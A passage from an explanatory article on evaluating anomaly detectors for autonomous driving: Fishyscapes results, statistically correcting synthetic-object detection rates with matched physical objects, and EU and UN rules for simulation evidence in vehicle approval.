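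Replacing the objects in a test can show whether developers had fitted their method to the old ones, but only if nothing else changes. In Fishyscapes Web, the blending changed along with the objects, which made the drop in embedding density's AP in June 2019 hard to interpret. Blum and colleagues had the programs in storage, so they could have separated the two causes by running a further edition with the March objects and the June blending.

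Keeping the test data secret doesn't fully prevent overfitting, because developers learn something from each score they receive. Suppose a team submits 20 equally good versions of a detector, and the scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of two points. The best of the 20 scores will on average be 3.7 points above the detector's true value. Versions of the same detector share many errors, so the actual overestimate would be smaller, but organisers still have a reason to limit submissions.

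Keeping the test images hidden does not remove the traces left by inserting objects into them. Replacing the objects with new ones will not reveal whether a detector relies on those traces if the blending stays the same.

### Separate results for each source

A single score for real and synthetic objects can hide a failure on the real ones. Blum and colleagues reported each dataset separately, and two of their methods, embedding density and a Dirichlet network, show why separate scores are useful. The Dirichlet network learns to output a range of possible class probabilities, which should be wide for unknown objects. The original results do not include the averages in the last column.

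| Method | Lost & Found (real): AP | Static: AP | Web, March: AP | Web, June: AP | Average AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet network | 34.3 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 43.6 | 34.2 |
| Embedding density, best variant | 4.3 | 62.1 | 78.9 | 41.9 | 46.8 |

Embedding density leads by more than 12 points on average, so anyone choosing by the average would have chosen it, but on the only test with real objects the Dirichlet network has eight times its AP. However, both methods had a false alarm rate of about 47% on that test.

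Separate columns show that results disagree, but not why. Blum and colleagues attribute the generally poor results on Lost & Found partly to its very small objects and partly to streets that look unlike those in Cityscapes. A more informative table would also divide the results by object size and distance, and would give the number of separate objects behind each value, since dividing a real set this finely soon leaves only a handful in each group.

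### A few real objects to correct many synthetic ones

A real subset such as Fishyscapes Lost & Found can indicate problems with inserting synthetic objects. If its objects match some of the synthetic ones, researchers can also use it to correct the synthetic detection rate.

The statistical method for this is prediction-powered inference. Researchers normally use it when a model has labelled a large dataset and people have labelled a small part of it. They average the model's labels to get a first estimate. They then compare the model's labels with the human labels on the small part to measure the model's average error, and subtract that error from the estimate.

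In a driving benchmark, the result on a synthetic object can take the place of the model's label. The team stages n physical objects. It also records each place without the object and inserts a synthetic copy there. For pair j, Rⱼ is 1 if the detector finds the physical object and 0 if it misses it, and Sⱼ is the same for the copy. With N further synthetic objects, the estimated detection rate for real ones is

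θ = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Rⱼ − Sⱼ)

Suppose a detector finds 85% of 5,000 synthetic objects, and the team has 100 pairs with these invented results:

| | Finds the physical object | Misses the physical object |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the synthetic copy | 68 | 14 |
| Misses the synthetic copy | 4 | 14 |

The detector finds 82 of the copies and 72 of the physical objects, so the correction is −10 points and the estimate is 75%. Its standard error is

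√(0.85 × 0.15 / 5,000 + 0.17 / 100) = 0.042

where 0.17 is the variance of the difference within a pair. The 100 physical objects alone would give 72% with a standard error of 4.5 points. The improvement is small. A team could reach the same precision with about 117 physical objects and no synthetic ones, so the 5,000 synthetic objects are worth about 17 real ones.

The synthetic objects become more valuable when the detector gets the same result on both versions of an object more often. If it found only the copy in five pairs and only the physical object in one, the standard error would fall to 2.5 points. Matching that precision with physical objects alone would take about 280 of them. In either case, adding to the 5,000 synthetic objects would barely reduce the remaining uncertainty, because nearly all of it comes from the pairs.

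A refined version of the method gives the synthetic results less weight when they are poor predictors. It starts from the rate on the physical objects and adds only a fraction λ of the difference between the two synthetic rates:

θ = mean(R) + λ(mean of S over the N objects − mean of S over the n pairs)

Setting λ = 1 gives the earlier formula, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the synthetic objects. For the pairs in the table, the best λ is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 73.8% with a standard error of 3.8 points.

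The correction is valid only if the pairs are a random sample of the same objects and scenes as the large synthetic set, or if the team can reweight them to match. This is hard with staged objects. If the pairs contain only buckets and chairs that one person can carry, they don't show how rendering affects the detection of a fallen tree. The pairs must also be independent, so 20 frames of one bucket count as one object. The developers must finalize the detector and its threshold before they see the results.

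Even a valid correction only converts the synthetic rate into a rate for physical versions of the same objects. If the synthetic set is mostly dragons, the corrected estimate applies to physical dragons, not to the objects found on roads.

Existing benchmarks cannot supply the pairs. Separate averages, such as those from SOS and CARLA-WildLife, cannot replace them, because they come from unrelated objects and correcting by their difference would add error instead of removing it. The team would also have to compute a new correction for every detector, since insertion affects some much more than others. This takes little work, because the team can run each new detector on the stored recordings. It should keep the recordings hidden, or developers will tune their detectors to the few objects on which every correction depends.

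### What regulators ask of simulation evidence

In the European Union, Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles. In the original 2022 text, Part 4 of Annex III bases the credibility of simulation tools on how the manufacturer manages its models, the team's expertise, a description of the tools and their limits, the origin of the data, and the checks on the results. An amendment of March 2026 revises parts of Annex III. Both texts are on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

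The 2022 text requires manufacturers to compare simulation with reality but sets no numerical limit for the difference. The manufacturer defines the required correlation and must justify that the tolerance "is acceptable for the test objective". The measures it may use include detection rate, the moment braking begins and the time left before a collision. The manufacturer may validate the sensor model separately or together with the simulated surroundings and the vehicle.

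The manufacturer must also trace how uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and structure affects the results. Depending on the outcome, it must add safety margins when it relies on the simulation. It gathers the evidence in a "simulation handbook", which the approval authority assesses. The authority may also run its own physical tests.

Several of the benchmark measures would fit this framework. Matched physical and synthetic objects would give a manufacturer evidence to support its tolerance, and inserted familiar objects would help it describe the simulator's limits. But the requirements for the tools do not specifically address unknown objects. A manufacturer needs enough validation scenarios to show that the tools will perform the same way in other scenarios, which is especially hard to show for objects nobody has listed. For example, a close match between simulated and real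 cars is weak evidence that the simulator also renders a torn sheet of insulation well enough.

The United Nations regulation on driver control assistance systems, which leave the driver responsible, has an annex of principles for assessing the credibility of virtual tools, according to the contents list on EUR-Lex.

The UN's rules for automated driving are newer and not yet final. Its vehicle regulation forum, WP.29, adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In its formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still calls the text a draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

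UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria. The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail criteria, Japan's representative explained in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

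A parallel Global Technical Regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), calls for virtual, track and real-world testing. A June 2026 proposal to amend it, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

Monitoring vehicles in service could eventually supply some of the real cases that benchmarks lack. The EU text on EUR-Lex requires manufacturers to report every year on safety-relevant events, normally per hour of operation or per kilometre, and to demonstrate that the system performs consistently with its pre-market assessment. If a manufacturer changes its system to fix a significant new safety problem, it must report this within a month and describe any scenario that it had not anticipated. These reports would cover unknown objects only if they led to a safety-relevant event, so they would leave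 out objects that a car passed without noticing.
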